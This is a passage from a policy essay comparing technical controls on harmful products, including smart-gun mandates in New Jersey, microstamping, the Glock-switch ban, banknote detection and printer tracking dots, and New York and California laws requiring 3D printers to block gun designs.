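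A record check covers every prescription opioid, so a patient cannot get around it by asking for a different brand. It does not directly affect people who buy pills on the street or take them from a relative, and dealers can bring in pills from states with weaker rules. Alpert and colleagues suggest that because of these gaps, fewer users would switch to heroin than did after the new tablet, since they could still find the pills they wanted. A stricter control on one drug can therefore do more harm than one with gaps if the people it shuts out can turn to something worse.

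The new tablet also put almost no burden on patients who took it properly, while a compulsory check takes a doctor's time and puts every patient's prescriptions in a state database. Alpert and colleagues favour treating addiction instead, arguing that people who no longer need the drug have no reason to look for a substitute, but they did not test that alternative.

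## Smart guns

Purdue had a crush-resistant tablet ready before the FDA blocked copies of the old one. New Jersey, by contrast, passed a law in 2002 to ban the sale of ordinary handguns in favour of smart guns, a safer kind that no company yet sold.

The safer kind is a personalised or "smart" gun, which fires only for people its owner has authorised. New Jersey's 2002 law, *Chapter 130*, defines it as a handgun with built-in technology that "automatically limits its operational use" and that nobody can readily switch off. Some designs recognise a fingerprint or face, and others detect an object the user wears, such as a ring with a radio chip. Like the car immobiliser, a smart gun is a block, and at its best it is passive in Haddon's sense. For example, the pistol from Biofire, a Colorado start-up, locks itself whenever it leaves an authorised hand.

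### Which deaths it could prevent

Almost 47,000 Americans die from gunshots each year. Smart guns cannot prevent most of these deaths because they stop only unauthorised users from firing.

Accidents are the clearest case for smart guns, but they cause few gun deaths. The Massachusetts General Court's *Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology Final Report* (2025) counts 463 deaths from accidental discharges in 2023, about 1 per cent of all gun deaths, and some of those shooters were presumably handling their own guns. The technology would be best suited to preventing accidents involving children. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* (2023), a study of children killed in accidental shootings found that most had been playing with the gun, and that in more than nine cases in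 ten someone had left it loaded and unlocked.

Suicides make up more than half of gun deaths. A smart gun would not stop its owner, who is an authorised user, but it could stop a teenager who takes a parent's pistol. The Massachusetts commission hopes that smart guns will protect people in a mental-health crisis, but they could protect only people who would have to use somebody else's gun.

The same limit applies to murder. A smart gun could stop a burglar who steals it from firing it, and it could prevent some school shootings, since three-quarters of the perpetrators used a family member's gun. In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025), Biofire's founder concedes that it does nothing about people who legally buy a gun to do harm. It also does little in a household that keeps an ordinary gun within reach.

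### A ban that one sale would set off

New Jersey's legislators meant to create a market for smart guns. The state had already put $1 million into developing the technology, a fifth of what the federal government allocated that year. The 2002 law offered a much larger incentive, because the first companies to make a smart gun would eventually have the state's handgun market to themselves.

A countdown would start once a single manufacturer had delivered a single production model to a dealer "in New Jersey or any other state". The state's attorney general would report that smart guns were available, and 24 months later would tell the state police to list the approved models. The police had six months to do so, and the ban would begin six months after that:

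24 + 6 + 6 = 36 months

From then on, a dealer who sold an ordinary handgun would be committing a crime. The law exempted antiques and pistols for certain shooting competitions. It also exempted guns for the police, at least until a commission judged smart guns good enough for officers.

Gun owners objected that the law used smart guns as a route to outlawing all other handguns, and they were right that it would ban the sale of those guns. The law's sponsor, the state senator Loretta Weinberg, told The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, that the industry was resisting the technology and that the law resembled those requiring seat belts or airbags. The aims are similar, but a driver with a seat belt can still use the car as before, while many gun owners doubted that a smart gun would fire when they needed it. The law addressed this worry by requiring any qualifying model to meet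 the reliability standards that its maker, or the industry, applied to ordinary handguns.

The first real test came in 2014, when the German company Armatix offered the iP1, a small-calibre pistol that fired only near a watch containing a radio chip. Two American gun shops announced that they would sell it, and they faced boycotts and death threats. As far as Maryland's regulators know, Armatix never sold the gun in the United States.

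Later that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not count as a smart gun under the law, because anyone could fire it while the watch was within range. *"Smart Guns," Dumb Policy* (2023), by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, recounts this decision. The protesters had blocked a pistol whose sale would not have started the countdown, though they could hardly have known that in advance, and the next model might have qualified.

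### Why the mandate worked against itself

New Jersey's law gave anyone who wanted to keep buying ordinary handguns there a reason to stop the first smart gun from going on sale anywhere in the country. Opponents only had to convince a few dealers that stocking the gun was a bad idea, which they could do without winning a vote or a lawsuit.

A boycott could easily wipe out a dealer's profit from smart guns. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 ordinary guns a year at a profit of $100 each, and hopes to sell 50 smart guns at the same margin. It would gain $5,000 from the smart guns, and would lose all of that if 5 per cent of its regular customers went elsewhere. The law offered a much larger reward, but it was at least three years away and would go mainly to manufacturers, while the boycott would hurt the dealer immediately.

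The European directive on immobilisers did not have this weakness because it set a date, October 1998, which drivers and dealers could not postpone by refusing to handle cars with immobilisers. Carmakers were also already selling the device, so the directive spread a working product, whereas New Jersey was trying to create one.

Kloepfer adds that the mandate scared off investors. Weinberg herself came to think that the law had done "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do", and spent years trying to change it. The New Jersey Legislature's 2014–15 bill *Requires firearm retailers to sell personalized handguns* would have put a duty on shops, but the ban remained law until 2019.

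### From a ban to a duty to stock one model

The New Jersey Legislature's *Establishes commission to approve personalized handguns* (2019) repealed the ban and created a seven-member commission to set standards and keep a list of approved smart guns. Within 60 days of the first approval, every gun shop in the state must offer at least one approved model, display it with a sign explaining its features, and take orders for any other model on the list. A shop that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $500 for the first violation, up to $1,000 for the second, and a six-month suspension of its licence after that. The law also made it an offence to tamper with a smart gun's lock, so a rule on users supports the technical restriction.

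Dealers may sell as many ordinary handguns as before, but lawmakers dropped a proposed exemption for shops that could show undue hardship (New Jersey Legislature, *Statement to Senate, No. 101*, 2019).

The 2019 law allowed six months for appointments to the commission, but the governor named its public members only in April 2021 (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The commission began meeting in 2022 and approved its standards in June 2023. The NRA complained that only five of the nine standards arguably concern performance and that none addresses the faults it had found in the iP1, a pistol that took 20 minutes to pair with its watch and then needed at least seven button presses and 12 seconds before it would fire. The complaint has some merit on detail, but the law also requires approved guns to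 meet the industry's usual reliability standards and to pass a test by an independent laboratory or the state police.

New Jersey had not approved any model by April 2025, when the state Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* described the approval process as still being created. In August 2026, Giffords, a gun-safety group, still wrote that a first approval would trigger the duty on shops.

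Kloepfer told Massachusetts legislators in 2025 that Biofire had not submitted its pistol to New Jersey and would not. He argues that he needs dealers' goodwill, and that forcing shops to stock the gun would turn dealers against it. Weinberg had already answered this argument in 2023, saying she would expect a manufacturer to care more about making a good product than about what shops have to stock.

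Biofire's refusal is easier to understand given how little the duty would bring in. New Jersey has a little over 300 gun shops. If each bought one Biofire pistol at the starting price of $1,499, initial sales would total about $450,000 at retail prices, for a company that has raised more than $50 million. Kloepfer also said in 2023 that Biofire was years away from being able to fill wholesale orders. The company would be risking its reputation among gun owners across the country for a small order that it might struggle to deliver.

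The second mandate therefore has a milder form of the first one's flaw, because it takes effect only after an application that the leading manufacturer does not want to make. The law lets a "manufacturer or other entity" apply, so someone else might submit a Biofire pistol. When The Trace asked whether the commission could list a gun without an application, the attorney general's office only repeated the wording of the law.

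Some supporters of smart guns also oppose the current law. Margot Hirsch, who runs a foundation that promotes gun-safety technology, told The Trace that the law still hinders development and that the commission lacks true experts. Her claim about the commission seems overstated, since one member invented a fingerprint gun lock.

### Three models on sale in 2026

Maryland has to review the technology every year, and its reports are the best running record of the market. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board (2024), which decides which handguns dealers in the state may sell, found no reliably available smart gun in June 2024. Two years later the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Twenty-Fifth Annual Report on the Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) counted three models on sale in the United States, one of them on the state's approved list:

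| Model | How it recognises the user | Price | Status in Maryland, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint and face | From $1,499 | On the list |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN code and Bluetooth | About $995 | Under review |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Ring with a radio chip | $1,895 to $3,495 | Not submitted |

The Lodestar pistol was due to follow, with listing set for 26 July if nobody objected. The board had approved it unanimously on 3 June, according to minutes in the Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*.

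The board sees some support for Biofire's view that New Jersey's first mandate held smart guns back, because development picked up at roughly the time of the repeal. But the timing is weak evidence, because Kloepfer began working on smart guns around 2012 and founded Biofire in 2016, both while the mandate was in force, and fingerprint readers and small cameras were improving throughout those years. A Florida company developed a smart shotgun in the late 1990s, before any mandate, and apparently never sold it. Colt, Remington and FN once indicated that they were working on personalised guns but seem to have stopped, and seven years after the repeal no major manufacturer has announced plans to return.

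Poor reliability is probably the strongest rival explanation. The iP1 was a poor product, and magnets could disable its lock. The Maryland board wrote in 2026 that no smart gun had yet proved broadly reliable, and it worried about flat batteries, a serious problem in a gun kept for emergencies. Lodestar recommends charging its pistol every day, while Biofire's battery lasts up to a month.

Some objections are about security. Biofire's trigger has no mechanical connection to the firing pin; a computer decides whether to fire. Kloepfer argues that this makes the pistol harder to defeat because there is no separate lock to remove. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Twenty-Fourth Annual Report on the Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) raises the possibility that a hacker could bypass the user check or even make the pistol fire automatically. Biofire was unable or unwilling to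 give the board independent tests of its security, so the dispute is unresolved.

Price matters too, though perhaps less than it did. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one. Lodestar's lower price is competitive with those of higher-end handguns, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*.

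Demand is hard to judge because none of the three companies publishes its sales. Biofire says that it has taken thousands of deposits, but each model suits only a few purposes. The Biofire pistol, for example, is too large to carry comfortably, and the company sells no holster for it. Suspicion has also continued since the ban ended. *LNK9*, a post on Women's Outdoor News, reports that the site's earlier posts about Lodestar's pistol drew hateful comments and lost it a few hundred followers. The site promotes the pistol under a partnership with Lodestar.

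The first mandate probably delayed the sale of smart guns in shops, because dealers saw from the threats in 2014 how risky selling them might be. But the mandate cannot be the main reason the market is so small now. Massachusetts chose a gentler approach than either New Jersey law. Its commission recommended a five-year sales-tax exemption for buyers of smart guns, and the version without a trade-in requirement passed ten to two, with the gun industry's representative in favour.

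### Holding adults responsible for children's access

New Jersey also regulated gun owners. By 2002 it had become one of the first states to hold parents responsible if their carelessness let a child get a loaded gun. Such a child-access law is an active, user-level control, and prosecution usually comes only after a child has found the gun.

The evidence for these laws is nevertheless much better than the evidence for smart guns. In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND, an American research organisation, gave its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws reduce both gun suicides and accidental shootings among young people. The Maryland board knows of no study of smart guns since a 2013 federal review, which found no smart guns on the market.

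Coverage explains part of the difference. A child-access law applies to every gun within reach of a child from the day it takes effect, including guns bought decades earlier. A smart gun protects only the households that buy one, and only if they lock up or get rid of their other guns. The law is weakest on compliance, and Kloepfer cites survey evidence that millions of American children live in homes with loaded, unlocked guns.

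The result seems to conflict with the Sri Lankan trial of lockable pesticide boxes, but many of the people at risk there could open the box themselves. Child-access laws concern locks that keep one person from using another person's gun, and smart guns help only in that situation.

The two controls can also interfere with each other. Biofire has marketed its pistol as one that owners can leave out in a living room, and the Maryland board is unsure whether doing so would comply with the state's storage rules. The board also fears that owners will trust the technology and stop locking guns away. Kloepfer wants storage laws to treat a smart gun as safely stored, and California already certifies Biofire's pistol as a safety device. The benefit of such a change would depend on what the pistol replaces, since it is safer than a loaded gun in an unlocked drawer but may add little for an owner who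 already uses a safe.

### California's microstamping rule

Some states have tried to make guns easier to trace rather than harder to fire. In microstamping, a tiny code on the firing pin or elsewhere inside the gun marks each cartridge case as the gun fires. Police who find a case at a crime scene can then identify the gun without having it. Offenders often leave cases behind but rarely leave the gun, and about half of American gun crimes go unsolved.

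California first required microstamping on new handgun models in 2007, but lawsuits by manufacturers and gun-rights groups delayed it. A 2023 law bans dealers from selling semi-automatic pistols without it from January 2028 if the state's justice department finds that the technology works, which it did in July 2025, and that suitable parts or pistols are available. The availability condition could have given manufacturers the same veto that New Jersey's laws did, but California's legislators allowed the state to pay other companies to make the parts, and dealers and gunsmiths to install them.

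The law required the state to have microstamping parts available for sale or distribution by July 2026. *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site, reports that a deadline has passed and the delays continue. *NSSF* (Knighton, 2026) reports that the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade body, considers the technology unreliable and ineffective. The Massachusetts commission accepts that the firing pin can wear down and that a criminal can replace it, but points out that examiners could still compare the ordinary scratches on a cartridge case. One of its members, Todd Lizotte, co-invented microstamping and disclosed a financial interest, although he has opened the patent to everyone.

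No state has fully put a microstamping law into effect, so its benefit has not been measured. Even a perfect stamp identifies the gun and not the person who fired it, so if the gun was stolen, the code leads to the theft victim.

### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

New York took a different approach in its 2026–27 budget, which bans new sales of pistols that a user can easily convert to fire continuously (The Post-Journal, *'Glock ban' included in state budget*). The conversion needs a "Glock switch", a coin-sized piece of metal or plastic that fits on the back of a Glock pistol or a copy of one. Federal law and more than half the states had already banned the switches, but people can make them cheaply on 3D printers. California passed a similar ban on sales of convertible pistols in 2025, to apply to dealers from July 2026.

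This bill takes a product off the market, and its incentives differ from those of New Jersey's first smart-gun law. Its sponsor, State Senator Zellnor Myrie, says sales can resume once the manufacturer changes the design so that a switch no longer fits so easily. Glock can regain a large market by altering a product it already makes, and its customers have no reason to obstruct the change.

George Borrello, a senator who opposed the bill, argued that violent people go unpunished in New York and that the state should enforce the laws it has. But the existing ban on switches has not stopped people from using them, which weakens his argument. Timing is a stronger objection, because the law lets current owners keep their pistols and lets shops sell their existing stock. Most convertible pistols will remain in circulation for years, and in the meantime the number of automatic weapons on the street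 will depend more on who can make a switch.

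## Printers that recognise banknotes, mark pages or refuse to print guns

The New York budget that restricted convertible pistols also covers the 3D printers on which people make Glock switches. From about 2029, shops in the state may sell only printers that will not make gun parts, unless a panel of experts finds that this cannot work. Paper printers and copiers have had similar controls since the 1990s. Many will not reproduce banknotes, and many colour laser printers add a nearly invisible code to every page. Neither control needed a statute, because central banks arranged both directly with the manufacturers.

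### A signal built into banknotes

In the early 1990s colour copiers were spreading from specialist print shops to ordinary offices. European central banks feared a wave of forged notes, according to ohuiginn's *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on government documents. Manufacturers feared that governments would shut down or tightly regulate their industry if forgers started using its products.

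Central banks put signals into banknotes for machines to detect. The best known is a pattern of five small rings repeated across the background. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, identified it in 2002 while experimenting with a colour copier that would not copy banknotes. On newer American 20-dollar notes, the rings are the zeros in scattered tiny yellow "20"s.

Another detector works in software. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group was responsible for it and offered it to companies that make computer hardware and image-editing programs. The group consists of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities, including the European Central Bank and the central banks of the United States and Japan, and works at the request of the governors of the G10 central banks. In January 2004 Adobe acknowledged that its image editor Photoshop contained the detector.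 Anyone who tried to open a scan of a protected note saw a warning instead of the picture.

The companies had several reasons to agree without a law. Almost all the copier makers were Japanese and belonged to one trade association, so the central banks could negotiate with the whole industry at once. The detector cost little, and hardly any lawful customer wants to copy money, so a company lost no sales by including it. By contrast, a dealer who sold smart guns could lose many regular customers. The copier makers also had reason to expect something worse if they refused, and ohuiginn suspects that they volunteered mainly to avoid a compulsory scheme.

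Detection is easy because the central banks control both the signal and the software that looks for it. They can choose a pattern that almost never occurs in other pictures and print it in the same form on every note. The software only has to find that pattern, not judge whether a whole picture looks like money. Forgers cannot easily avoid the signal, because a forged note has to resemble a real one and a faithful copy includes it.

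The detector stops some lawful users because it cannot distinguish a forger from a designer who needs a picture of a banknote for an advertisement. American rules allow colour pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real note. But the software may block a designer from scanning a note, even if they plan to shrink it to a legal size. Few people need to do this, though, and central banks supply pictures for some legitimate purposes.

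### Yellow dots that identify the printer

The mark on colour laser prints is a pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, that are hard to see on white paper but show up under blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, worked out how to read the dots on one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains that supporters sent in test pages and a small team, including an intern and two volunteers, compared the patterns. The dots encoded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number.

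On those printers the dots sit in a grid of 15 columns and eight rows, which the machine repeats over the whole page. Each column encodes a number. Seven of the rows stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and a reader adds up the rows that contain a dot. A column with dots in the rows for 16, 4 and 1, for example, gives

16 + 4 + 1 = 21

which could be the minute or the hour. The remaining row is a check, so that a reader can notice when a dot is missing or a speck of dirt looks like one.

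Xerox had already admitted that it provided the dots to the government, but indicated that only the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the United States, could read them. The Secret Service admitted that the dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers.

### The undisclosed agreement behind the dots

According to ohuiginn, the Japanese trade association offered central banks a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have started in 1993, about twelve years before EFF's discovery. Each manufacturer made its machines print a code and sent the association a list of its codes every year. The association compiled the lists into a program called BITMAP, which police could run on an ordinary computer with a scanner. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving it on floppy disks.

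The program appears to have identified only the manufacturer of the machine used to make a forged note. Investigators then asked a designated contact at that company, who identified the individual machine free of charge. Some companies were slow to help, and by 1997 the central banks' working group was collecting information on which ones.

The agreement had no published rule on what police could use the dots for. Europol, the European Union's police agency, began building a central register in 2000, and in 2003 persuaded EU governments to fund it to fight counterfeit money. By 2007 the register was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. ohuiginn calls this a typical case of surveillance expanding when the public cannot restrain it. Some of those documents may have been forged passports or certificates, which many people would want police to trace, but nobody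 had publicly considered that use when the manufacturers agreed to help catch counterfeiters.

EFF worried mainly about anonymous speech. Its lawyer Lee Tien compared the dots' possible victims to Soviet dissidents who passed round homemade pamphlets, and noted that no law prevented the American government from using the dots against its critics. Doing without a statute made the dots quick to introduce, but a statute could have limited the purposes for which police may read the code and required them to report how often they do so.

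Secrecy also weakened the control, because a mark can deter only people who know about it. Until 2005, nearly all the benefit must therefore have come from its use in investigations. Publicity since then might have deterred some casual forgers, but it has also warned careful ones.

### Reality Winner and the limits of the evidence

The best-known case involving the dots began in June 2017, when the news site The Intercept published a scan of a leaked secret American intelligence report. The government arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for the leak. Experts soon noticed yellow dots in the scan, and one of them, Rob Graham, decoded them with a tool that EFF had built. Many people concluded that the dots had given her away.

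EFF pointed out that the affidavit behind the arrest did not mention the dots and relied on other evidence. An internal audit had found that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the news site. She later pleaded guilty. Investigators could have read the dots and left them out of the affidavit, but they didn't need them, because her employer's print log had already reduced the suspects to six. The dots identify a printer, which in an office may serve dozens of people.

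EFF also found documents describing a newer technique, in which a printer slightly rearranges the dots it would print anyway. Users of colour laser printers should therefore assume that their pages are traceable, even if no yellow dots are visible.

### Why counterfeiting totals do not isolate either control

National counts of forged notes cannot show how much banknote detection or tracking dots have reduced forgery. Copier makers introduced both in the same period and sold the machines worldwide, so there is no obvious country without them to use for comparison. The euro has no earlier period to compare with either, because its first notes, issued in 2002, already carried the rings. Central banks were also improving the notes themselves. The United States added the rings to its 20-dollar note in 2003 along with new colours, and the totals don't separate the effects of the two changes. In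 Canada forgery peaked in 2004 and then fell sharply, but the central bank was also issuing notes with better security features and training shop staff to check them.

Both controls also leave out forgers who use printing presses. If a block on copiers stopped some casual forgers but professionals produced more, the total number of forged notes could stay the same. In the formula, s is the share of forged notes made on digital equipment, and this share probably differs a good deal between countries and years.

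A better test would resemble the Dutch study of immobilisers, which compared car models that got the device in different years. The dots on a forged note tell police which machine printed it, so in principle they could compare forgeries from machines with and without the detector. The authorities and manufacturers would then have to release data on a scheme they did not originally disclose. Without such a comparison, the case for banknote detection rests on its low cost and on making casual copying harder. That is a reasonable case for a detector that hardly burdens anyone, but it would be a poor one for a more intrusive control.

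### New York's law of May 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's budget bill on 27 May 2026, after the Assembly passed it 93 to 47 and the Senate 39 to 22 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. People who use one to make a gun generally print only part of it. That part is usually the one that would normally carry the serial number, according to the trade-press article *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (Fabbaloo, 2026). The result is a "ghost gun", which police cannot trace through sales records.

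Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must not start any job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer includes machines that carve objects out of a block of material, so the rule also covers workshop equipment that can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

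The state must first convene a working group with experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security, gun regulation and consumer safety. It has 90 days to do so. The group has a year to recommend standards, the state then has nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that:

3 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 36 months

The ban would therefore begin around the middle of 2029. If the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules unless the group later reverses that decision. The law sets no time limit for a reversal.

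The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it under safeguards with companies that develop the algorithms. Gunsmiths with both a state and a federal licence can buy a printer without the block once the attorney general has verified both licences. According to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by one can sue. A member of the gun industry who breaks the rule also faces a penalty of $5,000 for each product.

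The same budget made it a crime to share or possess certain gun design files in some circumstances. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) reports that legislators reduced these charges from felonies to misdemeanours before passing the bill, and added an exception for people who share a file with someone they reasonably believe will not print it illegally. They also dropped a requirement to sell every printer face to face, which would have been hardest on rural buyers. Because New York regulates both the printer and its user, it will be difficult to separate the effects of the two approaches.

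### California waits for a standard that nobody has written

California's bill, AB 2047, began with firmer dates. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analysed in June required the state's justice department to publish performance standards by September 2028 and, from December 2029, banned sales of printers without blocking. It set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a misdemeanour to disable the block in order to make guns. It also required the standards to set acceptable rates for failing to block gun parts and for refusing harmless prints.

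Legislators removed most of this in August. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September. Starting no later than July 2027, the justice department must check every three months whether ASTM International, an independent body that writes technical standards, has published one for print blocking. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

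| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen first | A state working group recommends standards | ASTM publishes a standard |
| Time to issue rules | Nine months | Two years |
| Sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| If blocking proves infeasible | Rules wait until the group changes its finding | The state can stop checking in July 2029 |
| Who is exempt | Licensed gunsmiths | Printers used only for film and theatre props |

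If ASTM published a standard just before the deadline, California's ban could start as late as mid-2032. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reports that ASTM had no such standard as of August 2026. The article speculates that senators knew the technology would not work, did not want to vote against a gun-safety bill, and left it to ASTM to kill the idea.

Like New Jersey's first smart-gun mandate, California's law takes effect only after an event that opponents can try to prevent. They would not need a boycott. Manufacturers can take part in writing ASTM standards, and those who dislike the duty may only have to let the work drag on until July 2029. However, companies that sell detection software would profit from a standard, so they have a reason to write one. The amendments gave the opposition stronger allies by removing an exemption for printers sold only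 to certain industries, such as aerospace and car making.

New York's trigger is harder to obstruct, since state agencies choose the expert group and a negative finding only pauses the process. But EFF objected to the draft bill because it would not require outside review of the group's findings. Large manufacturers could join the group and favour standards that smaller competitors cannot meet.

The California law does not affect people who keep the printer they own. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, describes existing machines as exempt, but the final text contains no express exemption. It forbids anyone to sell, or transfer for payment, a printer without the blocking technology, which on its face includes an old printer at a garage sale. The June version allowed private resale of older machines, and the justice department could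 restore that by regulation.

### The case for blocking at the printer

Supporters argue that printed guns are a small but fast-growing part of the problem. Everytown's *New York Shuts Down the 'Plastic Pipeline'* (2026), a statement from an American gun-safety group, reports that New York City police recovered nearly 600 ghost guns in 2022, of which only four were 3D-printed. By 2024 the printed share was nearly a quarter. Nationally, a federal report cited in Lieb's *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026) shows that the number of privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but it gives no separate figure for printed guns.

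Printers also help people whom gun shops would turn away get guns without a background check. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) lists recent Californian cases, including that of an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns.

Eleven states prohibit printing guns, and six more require printed guns to have a serial number. These laws regulate the user, and police usually discover a violation only after the gun exists. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, told ABC7 New York that building the restriction into the machine could be "a complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026).

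A more modest argument is that a block doesn't have to stop everyone. Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes supporters as betting that the extra trouble will put off most people who would otherwise make a gun at home. Car immobilisers had a similar effect, stopping many joyriders but few professionals. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because joyriders had to get past the immobiliser themselves in the street, while a person at home has plenty of time and can use a method someone else has published.

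The two states may also affect buyers elsewhere because they are large markets. EFF and Farrar expect manufacturers to prefer building one version for everyone over a special model for New York. That would cover more printers, but it would also burden people in states whose legislators never voted for the restrictions.

### Why a shape is harder to recognise than a signal

Gun designs carry no equivalent of the five rings on banknotes, because the people who publish them want printers to accept the files. The algorithm therefore has to determine an object's purpose from its shape alone.

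A forged banknote also has to match a single design, but EFF says an unlimited number of shapes can do the few simple mechanical jobs inside a gun. A designer can therefore change a part's appearance a good deal without making it useless.

Harmless objects can also resemble gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that a pipe might look like a gun part, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might look like a device for automatic fire. Toy guns and film props are designed to look like guns. Fabbaloo's articles argue that a barrel differs from a tube in what someone intends to do with it, which a scan of the shape can't reveal.

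Developers of the technology are more optimistic. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that sells software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that such search is mature and ready for this use. It compares dimensions and structural features, so it can find designs that resemble one in the library without being identical. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likens the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph. Unlike a tree, though, a person printing a gun may alter the design to avoid detection. Physna's software may well be good at finding similar parts for engineers who want to find them, but that is little evidence of how it would perform against people trying to evade it.

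Even a fairly accurate algorithm would refuse many harmless jobs, because so few jobs involve guns. Suppose the printers in a state handle 10 million jobs a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts. The algorithm catches 90 per cent of the gun parts and wrongly refuses only one harmless job in a thousand:

0.9 × 1,000 = 900 correct refusals

0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000 wrongful refusals

About eleven in twelve refusals would be mistakes. For even half of them to be correct, the printer could wrongly refuse only about one in 11,000 harmless jobs. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same problem. Refusing only close matches to known designs would reduce these mistakes but let through more guns. Banknote detectors largely avoid this trade-off because ordinary pictures almost never contain the signal they look for.

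Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA also have to compare designs with a list of dangerous ones, but for 3D printers the comparison happens in the customer's home, on a machine that has no description of the finished object. EFF explains that a printer receives a long list of movements, such as moving from one point to another while squeezing out plastic. The file for one simple rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. To check it, software would have to reconstruct the object from those movements, and most printers have too little computing power for that.

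### Surveillance and open-source printers

Manufacturers could get round this limit by sending every job to a remote computer for checking, or by making the printer accept files only from their own approved software, which would check the design before turning it into instructions for the printer's movements.

With remote checking, a company sees everything its customers print, including unreleased products and private projects. It could also keep the files, and EFF notes that New York's law has no safeguard against the most intrusive methods. EFF expects that once the system exists, others will ask to use it, for example to block spare parts that infringe a trademark. Farrar notes that no current plan extends the block beyond guns. But the worry is reasonable, because police first used the yellow dots to trace forged money and then began tracing other documents without any public decision.

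Approved software avoids some of the privacy problem but conflicts with the open-source programs that many hobbyists use to control their printers. Anyone may inspect and change these programs, so users could remove a block. A manufacturer would have to lock the programs out or persuade their developers to build in an approved check. The June version of the California bill allowed designs compatible with open-source software, provided that they were equally hard to defeat. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) criticised this concession because volunteers would have to meet standards that even companies might not manage.

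The cost of developing and updating the check would also be harder for small manufacturers to bear. A large manufacturer can spread it over many machines, while a small one may have to pay for another company's service or stop selling in the state. Customers could then be tied to one company's software and left with a useless printer if that company went out of business. Banknote detection caused no comparable disruption, partly because the central banks supplied the detector.

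Bruce Schneier, a security expert, makes a more general objection in *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026). He compares print blocking with the software publishers use to prevent people from copying films and music, and argues that both try to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one particular task. He expects print blocking to fail for the same reason. The comparison gives more reason to doubt that blocking will stop determined users than casual ones. Bill Decker heads the Association of 3D Printing, which supports the legislation in both states, but he told Lieb that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

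Someone whose printer won't make a gun might use an older printer, buy one in another state, build one from ordinary components or buy an illegal factory-made gun instead. EFF points out that factory-made guns already account for nearly all gun violence, which limits how much the laws could reduce shootings. The laws might still make it harder for a teenager to get a gun without meeting a dealer.

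Decker puts the number of 3D printers worldwide at over three million, up from about 30,000 in 2012. The laws don't change how any of these printers work. A printer can last for years, and the people most determined to make guns have until at least 2029 to buy one without a block on printing them.

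## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

An order for synthetic DNA is easier to check than a 3D-printing job, because the customer has to specify the finished product. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, whose sequence carries an organism's genetic instructions. A researcher enters the sequence they need on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, among many other things. A customer could also order part of a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check both the order and the customer before they make anything.

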